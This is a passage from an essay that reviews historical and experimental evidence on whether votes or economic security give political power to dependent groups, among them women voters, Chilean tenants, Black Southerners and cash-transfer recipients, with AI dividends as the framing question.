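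*Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (Miller 2008) compared the dates of women's suffrage laws with changes in public spending and child deaths. According to Fujiwara's summary, health spending rose by 36 percent within a year of suffrage and by 81 percent after five years. The money paid for door-to-door campaigns that taught families about hygiene. Child mortality fell by 8 to 15 percent, equivalent to about 20,000 fewer deaths a year nationwide. Deaths fell only from infectious diseases that better hygiene could prevent, so general prosperity is an unlikely explanation.

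Women might already have had more influence in the states that chose to let them vote. Miller tested this in an earlier draft, *Women's Preferences and Child Survival in American History* (2006), and found similar effects in states where the amendment imposed women's suffrage. Child mortality had also shown no unusual change just before the laws passed.

Children from disadvantaged groups also stayed in school longer. Kose, Kuka and Shenhav (2018) found that living under women's suffrage from birth to age 15 added about a year of education for Black children, who had previously averaged 5.2 years, and for white children in the South. Many Black mothers lived in Southern states that still kept them from voting, so some of their children may have benefited from other women's votes.

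In 1921 Congress began spending more than a million dollars a year on the health of mothers and young children. A historian whom Miller quotes attributes this mainly to politicians' "fear of being punished at the polls", since nobody yet knew how women would vote. Congress let the program end in 1929. Women could still vote, but by then they had turned out not to vote as a bloc, so politicians had less reason to fear them at the polls.

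These women had sources of power besides their votes. Their unpaid work at home was essential, and the hygiene campaigns depended on mothers to boil milk and wash food. They had also built large national organizations before most of them could vote. Their husbands, who had both jobs and votes, presumably wanted their children to live too. People demanding a share of AI profits would face much stronger opposition from those who had to pay.

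Poor women's votes had less effect in Norway. All men could vote in local elections from 1901, but women could only if they had enough property or income. In 1910, parliament gave the local vote to the remaining women. *The effects of voting franchise extension on education policy* (Falch, Strøm and Tovmo, 2021) compares places where this added many voters with places where it added few. More women voted, but school spending did not change systematically.

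Poor voters may not want more spending on public services, even if richer people pay most of the cost, because they may need their own share of the money for more urgent things. Falch and colleagues cite Chapman's study of nineteenth-century English towns, where spending rose when the middle class got the vote and fell when the poor did. An equal cash payment would appeal more to poor voters, so these results are stronger evidence against the idea that votes always bring bigger public services than against an AI dividend.

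Paid work may also have helped women get the vote. Falch and colleagues describe a model by Bertocchi in which women with low wages want higher taxes than men. As women's wages approach men's, men have less to lose by letting them vote. Data from 22 countries between 1870 and 1930 support the prediction that women get the vote sooner where the wage gap is smaller. By the same reasoning, people with no earnings would find it especially hard to win the vote, and others would have more to gain by taking it away from them.

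### Tenants in Chile

Most American women who depended on their husbands for money could at least vote in secret, but farm workers in Chile could not do so until 1958. Many of these workers were *inquilinos*, who lived on a landlord's estate under a long-term, often hereditary arrangement. An *inquilino* who voted against the landlord's wishes could lose both job and home.

*Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson 2008) compared election results before and after Chile introduced the secret ballot. Before the reform, right-wing parties, which traditionally represented landowners, did much better where landlords could control their workers' votes. Afterward, that difference disappeared. The workers had received no land and still depended on their landlords, so the republican writers were wrong if they thought only property could free a dependent person's vote.

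Landlords' control over votes also seems to have been worth a lot of money. Bellemare's *Land and Politics* discusses a later study in which land prices fell by about 26 percent where these arrangements predominated. The study's explanation is that buyers had been paying for the workers' votes as well as the land. But prices may also have fallen because some buyers expected the workers to elect governments that would raise farm wages or break up the estates. Chile did redistribute many large estates in the following years, until the 1973 coup.

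Neither result shows that the workers became better off soon after they could vote freely. Landlords also still needed people to farm the land, which limited how far they could punish all the workers on an estate for an election result they disliked.

### The Voting Rights Act of 1965

Before 1965, seven Southern states required voters to pass literacy tests, which white officials used to exclude Black people regardless of education. Six of the people who complained to a federal commission in Alabama in 1958 had doctorates. The Voting Rights Act banned the tests in these states and let the president send federal examiners to register voters. By 1968 the Black registration rate in the seven states had risen from 33.8 to 56.5 percent. In the four Southern states without tests, it rose from 60 to 71.4 percent.

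*Valuing the Vote* (Cascio and Washington, 2012) studied whether state governments then gave more money to places where Black people lived. It examined state aid to local governments between 1957 and 1982. To account for other changes in the South, such as school desegregation, it measured how much more aid shifted toward counties with larger Black populations in the seven states than in the other four.

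Counties in the seven states gained about 5 percent more aid per person for every 10 percentage points of Black population, so a county that was 40 percent Black would have gained about 15 percent relative to one that was 10 percent Black. The average county gained 12.4 percent, or 16.4 percent in a later version of the study that Salon's *How the prison industrial complex is corrupting American elections* (2015) describes. When Southern states took the vote from Black citizens in the late nineteenth century, it reduced the number of teachers per child in Black schools by 10 to 23 percent, according to *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* (Naidu, 2012).

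Black voters were well short of a majority in every Southern state, and the South had no Black governors and few Black legislators. White politicians shifted the money because Black votes could now affect whether they won. Alabama's governor George Wallace, who had promised "segregation forever" in 1963, was courting Black voters in the 1970s. The economic historian Gavin Wright adds that Black neighborhoods got more paved roads and streetlights, and local governments hired more Black workers, including police officers and firefighters.

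Wages also became more equal. *The Effect of Political Power on Labor Market Inequality* (Aneja and Avenancio-Leon, 2019) studies preclearance, a Voting Rights Act rule that required places with a record of discrimination to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. Aneja and Avenancio-Leon explain in Equitable Growth's *Voting rights equal economic progress* that they compared neighboring counties that were and were not subject to the rule. Election Law Blog reports that preclearance reduced the gap between Black and white wages by 5.5 percentage points between 1950 and 1980 and raised turnout by 6.5 to 11.5 points per election from 1968 on.

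The Voting Rights Act banned literacy tests and introduced preclearance at the same time, so studies of 1965 cannot separate their effects, as Ang points out. The federal ban on job discrimination also took effect that year, and it may have helped Black workers most in the places where employers had treated them worst.

Most of the extra state aid went to schools, which, like higher wages, would be less useful to people whom nobody wants to employ. Politicians' willingness to move public money toward people who can vote them out would matter more in an automated economy. But the federal government had to make Southern states let Black people vote freely, and no comparable outside power could make a national government respect its own citizens' votes.

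### When federal protection shrank

In Acemoglu and Robinson's basic model, nobody can take the vote away once people have it. But a right to vote can lose much of its protection without anyone abolishing it. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the Voting Rights Act formula that determined which places needed federal approval before changing their voting rules. The decision effectively ended this requirement, known as preclearance, after 48 years.

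*Disenfranchisement and Economic Inequality* (Aneja and Avenancio-León, 2019) found that the loss of minority political power was already increasing inequality in both public-sector and private wages. Election Law Blog reports that the effect appeared within about five years. Governments set public-sector wages directly, so a loss of political influence could plausibly affect them that quickly. But this is a short period, and job markets in the states that lost federal supervision may also have recovered from the 2008 recession differently than those in other states.

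State legislators have since proposed many new restrictions. UC San Diego's *The Voting Rights Act increased racial economic equality* counts more than 440 bills in 2021 alone with provisions restricting access to voting. But legislators introduced them in 49 states, most of which had never been subject to statewide preclearance, and many did not become law.

On April 29, 2026, the Court also weakened Section 2 of the act, which bans racial discrimination in voting nationwide. Minority voters had used Section 2 to challenge electoral maps that diluted their influence. Louisiana had created a second majority-Black congressional district in 2024. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, the Court ruled six to three that the new map was "an unconstitutional racial gerrymander", as NPR's *Supreme Court calls Louisiana's House map an 'unconstitutional racial gerrymander'* (2026) reports.

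Section 2 remains law, but the ruling changed the test courts had used for four decades. According to JURIST's *Divided Supreme Court affirms Louisiana gerrymander ruling* (2026), this is likely to make discriminatory maps significantly harder to challenge. The majority objected that Louisiana had relied too heavily on race. In a dissent quoted by NOTUS, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that states could now "systematically dilute minority citizens' voting power". The effect may be greater in 2028 than in 2026 because most filing deadlines for the 2026 congressional races had already passed, according to PBS Wisconsin's *US Supreme Court ruling voids Black majority congressional district in Louisiana*.

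Neither ruling took away anyone's right to vote, and literacy tests are still illegal. But a legislature can now more easily draw districts in which Black voters rarely decide who wins. District lines do not affect elections for governor, so Black voters keep more of their influence over governors, who help decide state spending.

Preclearance lasted much longer than the five or ten years people might have to wait for their votes to bring them an income. By the time it ended, Southern counties had received decades of additional state aid. In 2013 the Court left Congress free to restore preclearance with a new formula, but Congress has not done so.

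## What happened when people gained money or assets

New voters in Brazil and the American South got more public spending without first gaining property. The stakes-first view predicts that gaining money or assets also strengthens people's political voice, by making them more active in politics or freer in how they vote, even if their legal rights stay the same.

### A thousand dollars a month

OpenResearch, a nonprofit research group that Sam Altman helped to fund, tested this in two American states. Nonprofit organizations gave 1,000 randomly chosen people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. *The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers* set out the political analysis in advance, which made it harder to pick striking results afterwards. The researchers also checked official voting records, so they did not have to rely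 on people's memories.

*The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* (Broockman and colleagues, 2024) found that the money did not make people more politically active. Richer Americans vote more. If income itself were the reason, an extra $12,000 a year should have raised turnout by about the usual gap between people whose incomes differ by that amount. Broockman and colleagues could rule out an effect that large, but not a much smaller one. Recipients' trust in government and support for democracy did not change either.

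OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that almost all recipients said in interviews that the payments had not affected their political participation. People who avoided politics, with or without the payments, most often blamed its hostility, their own disillusionment, or a lack of knowledge or mental energy. Recipients did come to like their state's governor slightly more, which was one of the few changes. The governors had nothing to do with the money, so the researchers suspect that recipients were in a better mood. If so, payments may help whoever is in office without giving recipients more power.

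Some evidence also suggested that recipients came to see work as more important, even as a condition for getting government help. That belief would put them in an awkward position if nobody wanted their labor. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026), a recent review of American pilots, covers how much recipients themselves work, but whether payments discourage work matters less if there are few jobs to leave.

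The trial is a good test of whether extra income leads to political activity. It cannot show whether people would organize to defend a public payment, because the money came from private donors and was scheduled to stop after three years.

### Water in northeast Brazil

In the dry northeast of Brazil, many poor people ask local politicians for water or medical care and give political support in return. Political scientists call this exchange clientelism, and the politician a patron. Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues (2022), in *Vulnerability and Clientelism*, tested whether people would leave these relationships if their water supply were more secure.

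The study covered 1,308 rural households without piped drinking water, in 425 neighborhoods. Starting in January 2012, a Brazilian charity built a cistern for each participating household in 189 randomly chosen neighborhoods. Each cistern held up to 16,000 liters of rain or delivered water and cost about $1,000. A foreign development agency paid for them, and local politicians had no say in who got one. That year, the region had its worst drought in fifty years and held elections for mayors and councils.

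In the comparison group, 17.7 percent of people asked a politician for a private favor in a given year. The cisterns reduced this by 3.0 percentage points, give or take about 2.5 points. The reduction was nearly as large when the researchers left out requests for water. It was as large in the year after the election as in the election year, so it was not limited to the campaign.

These figures compare households by the group they were in, whether or not they had a cistern yet. By late 2012, only 67.5 percent of the first group had one. So did 20.2 percent of the comparison group, mostly because the federal government had begun paying for more cisterns. The effect of having a cistern was therefore probably about twice the difference between the groups that year.

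Bobonis and colleagues matched people to the voting machines they used and estimated that a cistern also made a person 10.1 percentage points less likely to vote for a mayor seeking reelection. Challengers gained about as many votes as the mayors lost. The 10.1-point estimate is very uncertain. By the researchers' preferred test, the probability of getting such a result by chance is about 4 percent, but the conventional margin of error runs from no effect to a loss of more than 20 points. Their *Response to "A Comment on Vulnerability and Clientelism (2022)"* reports that three other researchers have reproduced their results.

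People with and without cisterns rated their mayors as about equally honest and competent, so mayors did not lose these votes because people with cisterns thought less of them. Politicians visited both groups equally often and offered them similar handouts. Politicians had little reason to change their strategy for an average of 14 cisterns in a municipality of 49,000 people.

The secret ballot had not been enough to free these Brazilian voters. Nearly half of those surveyed had publicly declared support for a candidate, for instance by painting a wall of their house or wearing a campaign shirt. Such displays help convince politicians that a person will vote for them, and they were more common where the drought was worse. This supports the republican argument that people need economic security to vote as they wish, although the secret ballot alone had done a great deal for Chilean farm workers.

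The cisterns made individuals less dependent on politicians, but did not make them more powerful as a group. People with cisterns were no more likely than those without to vote, or to ask politicians for better roads, schools or clinics. Very few people in either group made such requests.

### Why a cistern did more than cash

Each recipient in the American trial got $36,000 in total, enough to build 36 cisterns. Yet the cash did not change which party people supported, while the cisterns seem to have changed many votes. Turnout did not change in either experiment.

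The Brazilian households had a more urgent need, since many had trouble getting water during a severe drought. The Americans had low incomes, but extra cash did not usually free them from having to ask a politician for help. The cistern study helps separate need from dependence on a patron. Before the campaign, some people had talked to a local politician at least once a month, which the researchers took as a sign of clientelism. They were no poorer than their neighbors, but the cisterns reduced their requests by 10.9 percentage points, from 28.5 percent. There was no clear reduction among everyone else. The researchers could not assign patrons at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the difference in their responses is the best evidence that security changes political behavior mainly by freeing people from dependence on a particular person.

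A trial in Finland also suggests that dependence matters more than income. In 2017 and 2018 the government paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people a basic income of 560 euros a month. Others got about the same amount in ordinary unemployment benefits, but could lose it if they stopped looking for work. *Policy feedback and voter turnout* (Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen, 2024) compares voting records for 655 of the recipients and 53,867 of the others. In the April 2017 local elections, 36 percent of the comparison group voted. Turnout among recipients was 2.9 points higher, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Among people who were neither very likely nor very unlikely to vote, the gain was 6.5 points, and most of it remained in the 2019 national election, after the payments had ended.

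The gain in voting appeared among people who remained unemployed, who had received almost no extra money. People who found jobs kept the basic income on top of their wages but did not vote more. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, but Hirvonen and colleagues think the removal of conditions explains the result more than income does. In a separate survey, recipients also trusted parliament more and felt more able to influence society. The findings are encouraging for people without work because they suggest a government can make its benefits less damaging to political participation without making them larger.

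A cistern also lasts for years, while the American payments were temporary. People might stay on good terms with a patron if they knew their new income would soon stop. But the Finnish recipients knew from the start that their payments would last only two years, and turnout still rose within four months. None of these trials compared permanent and temporary versions of the same benefit, so we can only guess whether permanence matters.

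The result can also depend on who provides the benefit. In the Brazilian city of Maricá, the local government pays a basic income that residents can spend only in the city. Araújo estimates that it raised turnout by about 3 percentage points. But Kerler and Araújo (2025), in *Distributive politics and asymmetric participation*, argue that the incumbent's supporters were more likely to register, which gave the incumbent an advantage. People had to register as voters in Maricá to get the money, and many expected politicians to favor their own supporters. The city's payment therefore helped its incumbent, whereas mayors lost votes when a foreign donor provided cisterns. A national AI dividend could have either effect, depending on whether officials could choose who received it.

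### The Cherokee payments

In the late 1990s the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians opened a casino in North Carolina and began sharing part of the profits equally among its members, whatever their income or work. Researchers were already following 1,420 children in the area, about 350 of them Native American. In *Human Capital and Voting Behavior across Generations*, Akee, Copeland and colleagues (2020) matched these children and their parents to voting records and compared families that received the payments with neighbors who did not.

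The payments, which Hirvonen and colleagues put at about $4,700 a year, had no effect on whether parents voted. But children from the poorer families were more likely to vote when they grew up, which substantially narrowed the voting gap with children from richer families. Akee and colleagues conclude that the skills and habits behind voting develop long before people are old enough to vote. This would explain why three years of cash had so little effect on American adults.

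This evidence is weaker than a randomized trial would provide, because the main result comes from part of a small group in one community, and the tribe also spent casino money on public services that may have helped its children. Even if the result is right, a dividend that began when a child was eight could not affect that child's vote for ten years, and by then the public might have lost much of its labor leverage. The Cherokee families could count on the payments in the meantime partly because members elect the tribal government that owns the casino, which gives them some control over the payer.

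### Why pensioners defend their pensions

Adults may still become politically active if they have a public benefit to defend. Political scientists call the effects of an existing policy on later politics "policy feedback", and their best-known example is Social Security, the American public pension.

Richer people are usually more active in politics, but Campbell (2002), in *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens*, found that poorer pensioners were more likely than richer ones to write to elected officials about Social Security. The richest were also less likely to say it had influenced their vote. Richer pensioners had less to lose, since in 1992 the program provided only 18 percent of income for the richest fifth of older Americans, compared with 82 percent for the poorest fifth.

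Retirement gave older Americans time for politics. In a 1990 survey, they reported more than 12 hours of free time a day, compared with five for people aged 35 to 49. They had about half the family income of that younger group and much less schooling, yet they voted more than younger Americans. Political parties contacted poor pensioners as often as rich ones, but did not do the same among younger people. Scholars Strategy Network's *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be* summarizes Campbell's view that Social Security increased political activity among older people and made it more equal.

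Campbell's evidence comes from surveys, so it can't show as clearly as a randomized trial would that Social Security caused all this activity. Older people may vote more partly because they have had decades to form the habit, but habit doesn't explain as easily why the poorest were the most active on this one issue. Older people's votes also seem to have frightened politicians. When President Reagan proposed cutting benefits for early retirees in 1981, the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a resolution against cutting them unfairly.

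People living on an AI dividend would resemble pensioners in having plenty of free time and depending heavily on one public payment. If everybody received it, they would also be a much larger group. Unlike pensioners, though, people who had never worked would not have paid in. Campbell thinks those contributions remove the stigma that often keeps people on welfare from defending their benefits. A law could instead make the dividend a return on property that every citizen owned, though voters would have to accept that description.

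Aid to Families with Dependent Children, an American program for poor families, shows what can happen without that acceptance. Its recipients depended on public money too, but officials supervised them closely. Hirvonen and colleagues cite research by Joe Soss, which found that this experience persuaded recipients that government did not listen to people like them and made them less likely to vote. Congress abolished the program in 1996. Most voters had never expected to need it, and they might feel the same way about a payment only for people displaced by AI. A universal dividend would avoid that problem because everyone would receive it.

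Even pensioners mainly protect people who already have a pension. In 1983 Congress voted to gradually raise the age for a full Social Security pension from 65 to 67, but only for people then 45 or younger. Recipients of an AI dividend might likewise keep their payments while Congress reduced those of people too young to vote.

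## Votes without land after the American Civil War

Unlike American pensioners, who use their votes to defend a payment they already have, the four million people who came out of slavery after the Civil War had almost no property to defend. Black men across the South could vote from 1867, and many kept voting for about 25 years, but few of their families owned a farm. By the early twentieth century, Southern states had taken the vote from nearly all Black men. Whether owning land would have protected their right to vote is one of the oldest arguments about Reconstruction, the period of federal intervention in the South after the war.

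### Forty acres for a few months

On January 12, 1865, General William T. Sherman and Secretary of War Edwin Stanton met twenty Black ministers and church officers in Savannah, Georgia. Their spokesman, Garrison Frazier, had bought his own freedom eight years earlier. The Freedmen and Southern Society Project's *Minutes of an Interview Between the Colored Ministers and Church Officers* records that he defined slavery as "receiving by irresistible power the work of another man". He said freed people could best take care of themselves if they had land and farmed it by their own labor. Women, children and old men would farm while young men joined the army to help the government maintain their freedom. Nobody asked him about the vote, and he did not mention it.

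Four days later, *Sherman's Special Field Order, No. 15* reserved the islands south of Charleston, the abandoned rice fields up to thirty miles inland, and the land along the St. Johns River in Florida for freed people. Facing History & Ourselves' *Savannah Freedpeople Express Their Aspirations for Freedom* (2023) gives the total as 400,000 acres, in plots of 40 acres. About 40,000 people settled there, according to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Sherman's Field Order No. 15*. Sherman had a military reason for the order, since thousands of former slaves were following his army and he could not spare supplies to feed them. The settlers never had secure title, as the Lowcountry Digital History Initiative's *After Slavery* points out.

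Andrew Johnson, who became president after Lincoln's assassination that April, pardoned many of the planters and gave most of the land back to them that fall. The Freedmen's Bureau, the federal agency for helping former slaves, had to obey him. General Rufus Saxton, its assistant commissioner for South Carolina, Georgia and Florida, had asked "as a matter of simple justice" that the settlers keep the land. A committee of freedmen on Edisto Island, South Carolina, wrote to the bureau's head that they could now either leave or stay and work subject to the planters' will, as before. The freedmen could not vote against Johnson, and the army that had protected their farms now helped evict them.

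### Stevens and Douglass

In September 1865 Thaddeus Stevens, a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania, proposed that the government break up the plantations by confiscating about 394 million acres from some 70,000 of the richest rebels. It would give about a tenth of the land to a million freedmen, 40 acres each, and sell the rest to pay war debts and pensions. Stevens doubted that republican institutions could survive in a society of great landlords and serfs. He told the House in 1867 that homesteads were worth far more to freed people than an immediate right to vote, although freed people were owed both.

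Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and become the country's best-known Black leader, put the vote first. In *What the Black Man Wants* (1865), he argued that without it a freedman "holds his liberty as a privilege, not as a right" and remains at the mercy of everyone around him, even though he has escaped his master. Douglass also argued that white Southerners would hate the federal government for years, and that Black voters could serve as its counterweight in the South.

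Congress gave freedmen the vote but not land. In February 1866 the House voted 126 to 37 against Stevens's proposal to give them forfeited estates. Most Republicans disliked confiscating private property, and some Northern businessmen feared that freed people with their own farms would stop growing cotton. But Black votes would help Republicans govern the South.

The Southern Homestead Act of 1866 offered public land in five states. In *Free Land and Black Property Ownership* (2010), the economist Melinda Miller explains why so few freed people benefited. They had to apply in person, usually in the state capital, and Mississippi had no land office until August 1868. Successful applicants got land but generally no tools, seed or animals. By October 1869, only about 4,000 of the 11,633 applicants were Black, and many of their farms failed. Congress repealed the act in 1876.

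Douglass later gave land more weight. In an 1880 speech, he said that if the nation had listened to Stevens and his ally Charles Sumner, freed people would not be begging their old masters for permission to work.

### What Black voters won

The Reconstruction Acts of 1867 put ten Southern states under military rule and required them to write new constitutions with Black men voting. Of the 1,027 delegates who wrote them, 258 were Black, according to the Equal Justice Initiative. The Fifteenth Amendment, ratified in 1870, banned racial restrictions on voting nationwide. As late as 1876, about three quarters of eligible Black men voted in Louisiana and South Carolina, according to figures Naidu cites.

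Black officials used their new power to raise taxes. Logan (2020), in *Black Officeholders and Spending on Public Goods*, matched officials to the counties they served and estimated that each additional official raised county taxes by more than 20 cents per person, over an hour's pay for a laborer. Counties that elected Black officials might have wanted higher taxes anyway, so Logan used the number of free Black people in each county before the war to predict how many officials it would have, since many of these officials had been free before 1865. This method works only if free Black communities affected taxes in no other way. They were better off and better educated than former slaves, so they may also have pressed harder for schools.

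Much of the money went to schools, which the South had barely provided before the war. Logan links a typical increase in the number of Black officials to 34 more Black pupils and 125 more white pupils in a county. White families therefore also benefited from Black votes, but most still did not defend Black people's right to vote.

Black officials also hoped that taxes would persuade planters to sell unused land. But higher taxes in 1870 were followed by fewer farms in 1880, so the large estates did not break up. South Carolina, where most voters were Black, went further and bought land to resell in small plots. Its land commission was corrupt at first but eventually settled about 14,000 Black families. This is the clearest case of freed people using their votes to get land, and no other Southern state copied it.

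Votes may also have helped some families buy farms. Frieden, Grossman and Lowery (2025), in *Was Freedom Road a Dead End?*, compared counties by their Republican vote and by how many federal troops were within reach. Where Republicans won in 1870, local property taxes were about a third higher than average, and higher taxes went with more Black children in school. Where there had been one standard deviation more troops, the share of Black farmers who owned their farms in 1900 was 2.3 percentage points higher. These are correlations, since Frieden and colleagues do not claim that the army chose its posts at random. They suggest that, because literacy was harder for a legislature to take away than the vote, gains in schooling and property outlasted the political power that had helped produce them.

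### How white Southerners took the vote back

Attacks on Black officials were most likely where taxes were highest. In *Whitelashing*, Logan (2023) found that an extra dollar of county tax per person in 1870 raised the likelihood of a violent attack on a Black official by more than 25 percent. A dollar was a large difference, since counties with Black officials collected only $1.56 per person on average. By 1880 that average had fallen to 89 cents, and taxes fell furthest where there had been attacks. Counties that had never had a Black official still collected nearly a dollar per person.

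The federal government resisted this violence for a time, and its prosecutions under the Enforcement Acts of 1870 and 1871 largely suppressed the Ku Klux Klan. Other armed groups soon replaced it. On Easter Sunday in 1873, white attackers killed about a hundred Black people who had occupied the courthouse in Colfax, Louisiana, after a disputed election. Prosecutors brought charges under the Enforcement Acts, but the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Cruikshank* (1876) that they could not use the acts this way. A year later, a settlement of the disputed presidential election ended the army's role in protecting the South's last Republican governments.

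Black men still voted in large numbers in many places. In 1890 Republicans tried to strengthen federal supervision of elections, but Democrats blocked the bill, and in 1894 they repealed much of the existing enforcement law. Mississippi wrote a new constitution in 1890 to exclude Black voters without mentioning race, and other states followed with poll taxes, literacy tests or both. The poll tax was never more than two dollars, but sharecroppers, who farmed a landowner's fields for part of the crop, rarely had cash. Some states required voters to pay the tax at least six months before the election, along with any unpaid tax from earlier years.

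The political scientist V. O. Key thought that poll taxes and literacy tests merely formalized an exclusion that fraud and violence had already achieved. Acemoglu and Robinson take a similar view of the South in their work on captured democracy. Naidu tested the laws' effect by comparing neighboring counties on opposite sides of state borders, where farming conditions were similar but the voting rules changed at different times. Each new poll tax or literacy test reduced turnout by 8 to 22 percent. The laws also damaged Black schools but had no clear effect on the number of teachers for white children.

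Landowners gained, with farm values rising by about 3.5 percent per acre. Farms did not clearly produce more, which suggests that buyers expected lower taxes or cheaper labor. The Black population fell by about 4 percent as people left. Naidu used earlier census records to estimate how large a pay cut would have driven away that many people, and concluded that Black workers lost the equivalent of at least 15 percent of their annual income. Poor white people seem to have gained little. When all Southern counties are included, the effects on turnout and schools remain, but the fall in the Black share of the population disappears. The rise in land values is about half as large and could be due to chance. Because the 15 percent estimate depends on the population decline, it is much less certain than the damage to schools.

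### Where freed people could claim land

Some Cherokees had also owned Black slaves, and the Cherokee Nation, in what is now Oklahoma, had sided with the Confederacy. In an 1866 treaty, the United States made the Nation accept its former slaves as citizens. Every citizen could claim the Nation's unused public land by fencing and farming it, so these freed people could have farms without anyone confiscating an estate. Federal officers gave them tools and seed and stopped others from driving them off their claims.

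*Forty Acres and (No) Mule Reduced Racial Inequality* (Miller, 2022) reports that by 1880, 67.8 percent of Black male household heads in the Cherokee Nation owned a farm, almost the same proportion as among other Cherokee citizens. In the rural South, 12.3 percent of Black household heads owned one, compared with 52.1 percent of other household heads. Miller also finds that Black adults in the Cherokee Nation started out less literate than those in the South but had overtaken them by 1900, and that their children were more likely to be in school.

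Freedmen in the Cherokee Nation complained to a Senate committee in 1885 of violence, unfair trials, bad schools and exclusion from voting, so a lack of prejudice does not explain why the Cherokees granted them land. The same policy might not have had the same results in the South, because the Nation had plenty of unclaimed land and few planters who needed workers.

These freed people had political rights as well as land. The treaty gave them full legal citizenship, and voters elected at least seven of them to the national council between 1875 and 1906, according to Visit Cherokee Nation's *Cherokee Freedmen*. Their land also did not protect their votes for long. The Cherokee Nation became part of the new state of Oklahoma in 1907, and in 1910 the state adopted a literacy test that exempted most white men. The Supreme Court struck down the test in 1915.

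### Did the vote fail for want of land?

Land is central to W. E. B. Du Bois's *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935), where he wrote that a 40-acre farm for each freed family would have made "a basis of real democracy in the United States". In 1903 he had called the ballot "the only method of compelling the South to accept the results of the war", and he never thought it had been a mistake to give Black men the vote. But he came to believe that voters who depended on planters for work could not keep political power once the North withdrew its support.

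There is good evidence that this dependence mattered. In Mississippi, white political clubs refused to employ Black men who voted Republican. Parties printed their own ballots, so employers could often see which one a man used. Frieden and colleagues found that federal protection and Black voting brought smaller gains in cotton country, where planters controlled the land and could deliver huge Democratic majorities from the people who worked it. A family with its own farm would have been harder to threaten this way.

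In *Reconstruction* (1988), the historian Eric Foner argues more cautiously that land would have weakened the planters and let freed people choose when, or whether, to work for others. He adds that it would not have made them secure, because many white farmers who owned land still lost their independence to debt and falling cotton prices.

Land would also have been little protection against a mob. Many Black officials had been free before the war and were better off than most freed people, yet attackers targeted more than one in ten of them. Alabama's 1901 constitution allowed a man who could not read to qualify for the vote if he owned 40 acres, but white registrars left only about 3,000 of the state's 181,000 Black men of voting age on the rolls. That was fewer than the number of Black Alabamians who owned farms.

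### Did both fail for want of force?

Federal power seems to have mattered more directly. One Freedmen's Bureau official reported that wrongs against freed people increased "just in proportion to the distance from the United States authorities". The army went from roughly 200 posts in 1871 to 70 in 1876. Broadstreet's *Sustaining Democracy with Force* describes a study that followed counties through these closures and found that nearby troops made the election of Black legislators more likely. Many posts closed simply because Congress had cut the size of the army, which makes this better evidence than a comparison of counties at one moment. *Democratization, De Facto Power, and Taxation* (Chacon and Jensen 2019) also found that occupied counties had fewer political murders, and that taxes fell more there after the soldiers left.

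The history of land also fits an explanation based on force. Sherman's settlers lost their farms when the army turned against them, and the Cherokee freed people kept theirs while federal officers protected them. Force therefore explains the loss of both land and the vote better than a lack of land explains the loss of the vote.

But the army's use depended on who controlled it. In 1865 a president who owed freed people nothing decided how to use it. From 1867 Congress decided, and its majority wanted freed people's votes. Protection was strongest while Republicans thought they needed Southern support, and their interest faded once they could win national elections without it. Freed people were a minority in the country, so their votes could not guarantee that the army would stay. A national majority living on an AI dividend would have a stronger claim to command the armed forces, provided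 those forces still obeyed the winner of an election.

### The planters' need for labor

Planters still needed Black workers and tried hard to keep them. In 1865 and 1866, Southern legislatures passed Black Codes, which punished people for leaving a job or having none. Later laws penalized employers who hired away a neighbor's workers, and states leased convicts to private employers. The need for labor was one reason for refusing freed people land, since families with their own farms might stop working for planters.

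It also gave freed people some leverage. By refusing to work in gangs as they had under slavery, they pushed many planters into sharecropping, which at least let each family work its own plot. Sugar workers could ruin a crop by stopping work at harvest time. In 1887 about 10,000 sugar workers, most of them Black, went on strike in Louisiana with the Knights of Labor. Planters evicted the strikers, and armed white men killed at least 30 Black people in the town of Thibodaux. Although the planters needed workers, they were unwilling to bargain when they could use violence instead.

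Labor leverage did more to protect Black schools. After disfranchisement, Black parents could no longer vote for better schools, but they could move to places that had them. In 1910 North Carolina's school superintendent warned that threats to cut Black education would drive away the best Black residents and cause "a complication of the labor problem". Naidu cites Robert Margo's finding that this fear led Southern counties to provide some schooling for people who had no vote.

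Owners of automated companies would not need cheap labor as the planters did, so people might find it easier to win an economic stake than freed people did. But Logan's evidence ties the attacks on Black officials to taxes, which these owners would still want to avoid. The owners would also have no reason to provide the minimum that Southern counties offered to keep their workers. On balance, the difference makes the Southern experience more worrying for people whose labor nobody needs, because losing the vote would probably harm them more than it harmed freed people.

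Black Southerners eventually recovered some political voice by leaving the South, which they could do because employers elsewhere wanted their labor. During the First World War, Northern factories lost their supply of European immigrants and began hiring Black workers, and about six million Black people left the South between then and 1970. In the North they could vote, which gave politicians there a reason to listen to them when Congress considered the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

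## Washington and Du Bois on economic progress and civil rights

Stevens and Douglass had disagreed about land and votes while Congress could still provide either. By the 1890s Southern states were taking away Black men's votes, and Black leaders had to decide what Black Americans could gain without federal help. Booker T. Washington, a former slave who ran the Tuskegee Institute, a vocational school in Alabama, wanted them to concentrate on learning skills and acquiring property. W. E. B. Du Bois, a sociologist and historian from Massachusetts, wanted them to keep demanding the vote.

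### Washington's case

Washington became famous for his *Atlanta Exposition Address*, a speech at an 1895 trade fair. In it, he criticized freed people for having begun "at the top instead of at the bottom" by seeking seats in Congress before land and industrial skills. He accepted social segregation, and he asked white employers to hire not immigrants but Black Southerners, who had worked "without strikes and labor wars". He also warned that Black people were a third of the South's population and could either help the region prosper or hold it back.

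Washington expected rights to follow from usefulness. People with skills would make things their neighbors wanted to buy, and no race that did so would be "long in any degree ostracized". They would then acquire property and pay taxes, and white Southerners would come to respect them, grant them political rights and protect those rights. In *Up from Slavery* (1901), he wrote that these rights would not come through "outside or artificial forcing". His evidence was his own invitation to speak in Atlanta, which he thought the organizers would have refused if Northerners had demanded it. But honoring one speaker required the organizers to give up very little, far less than sharing power would have.

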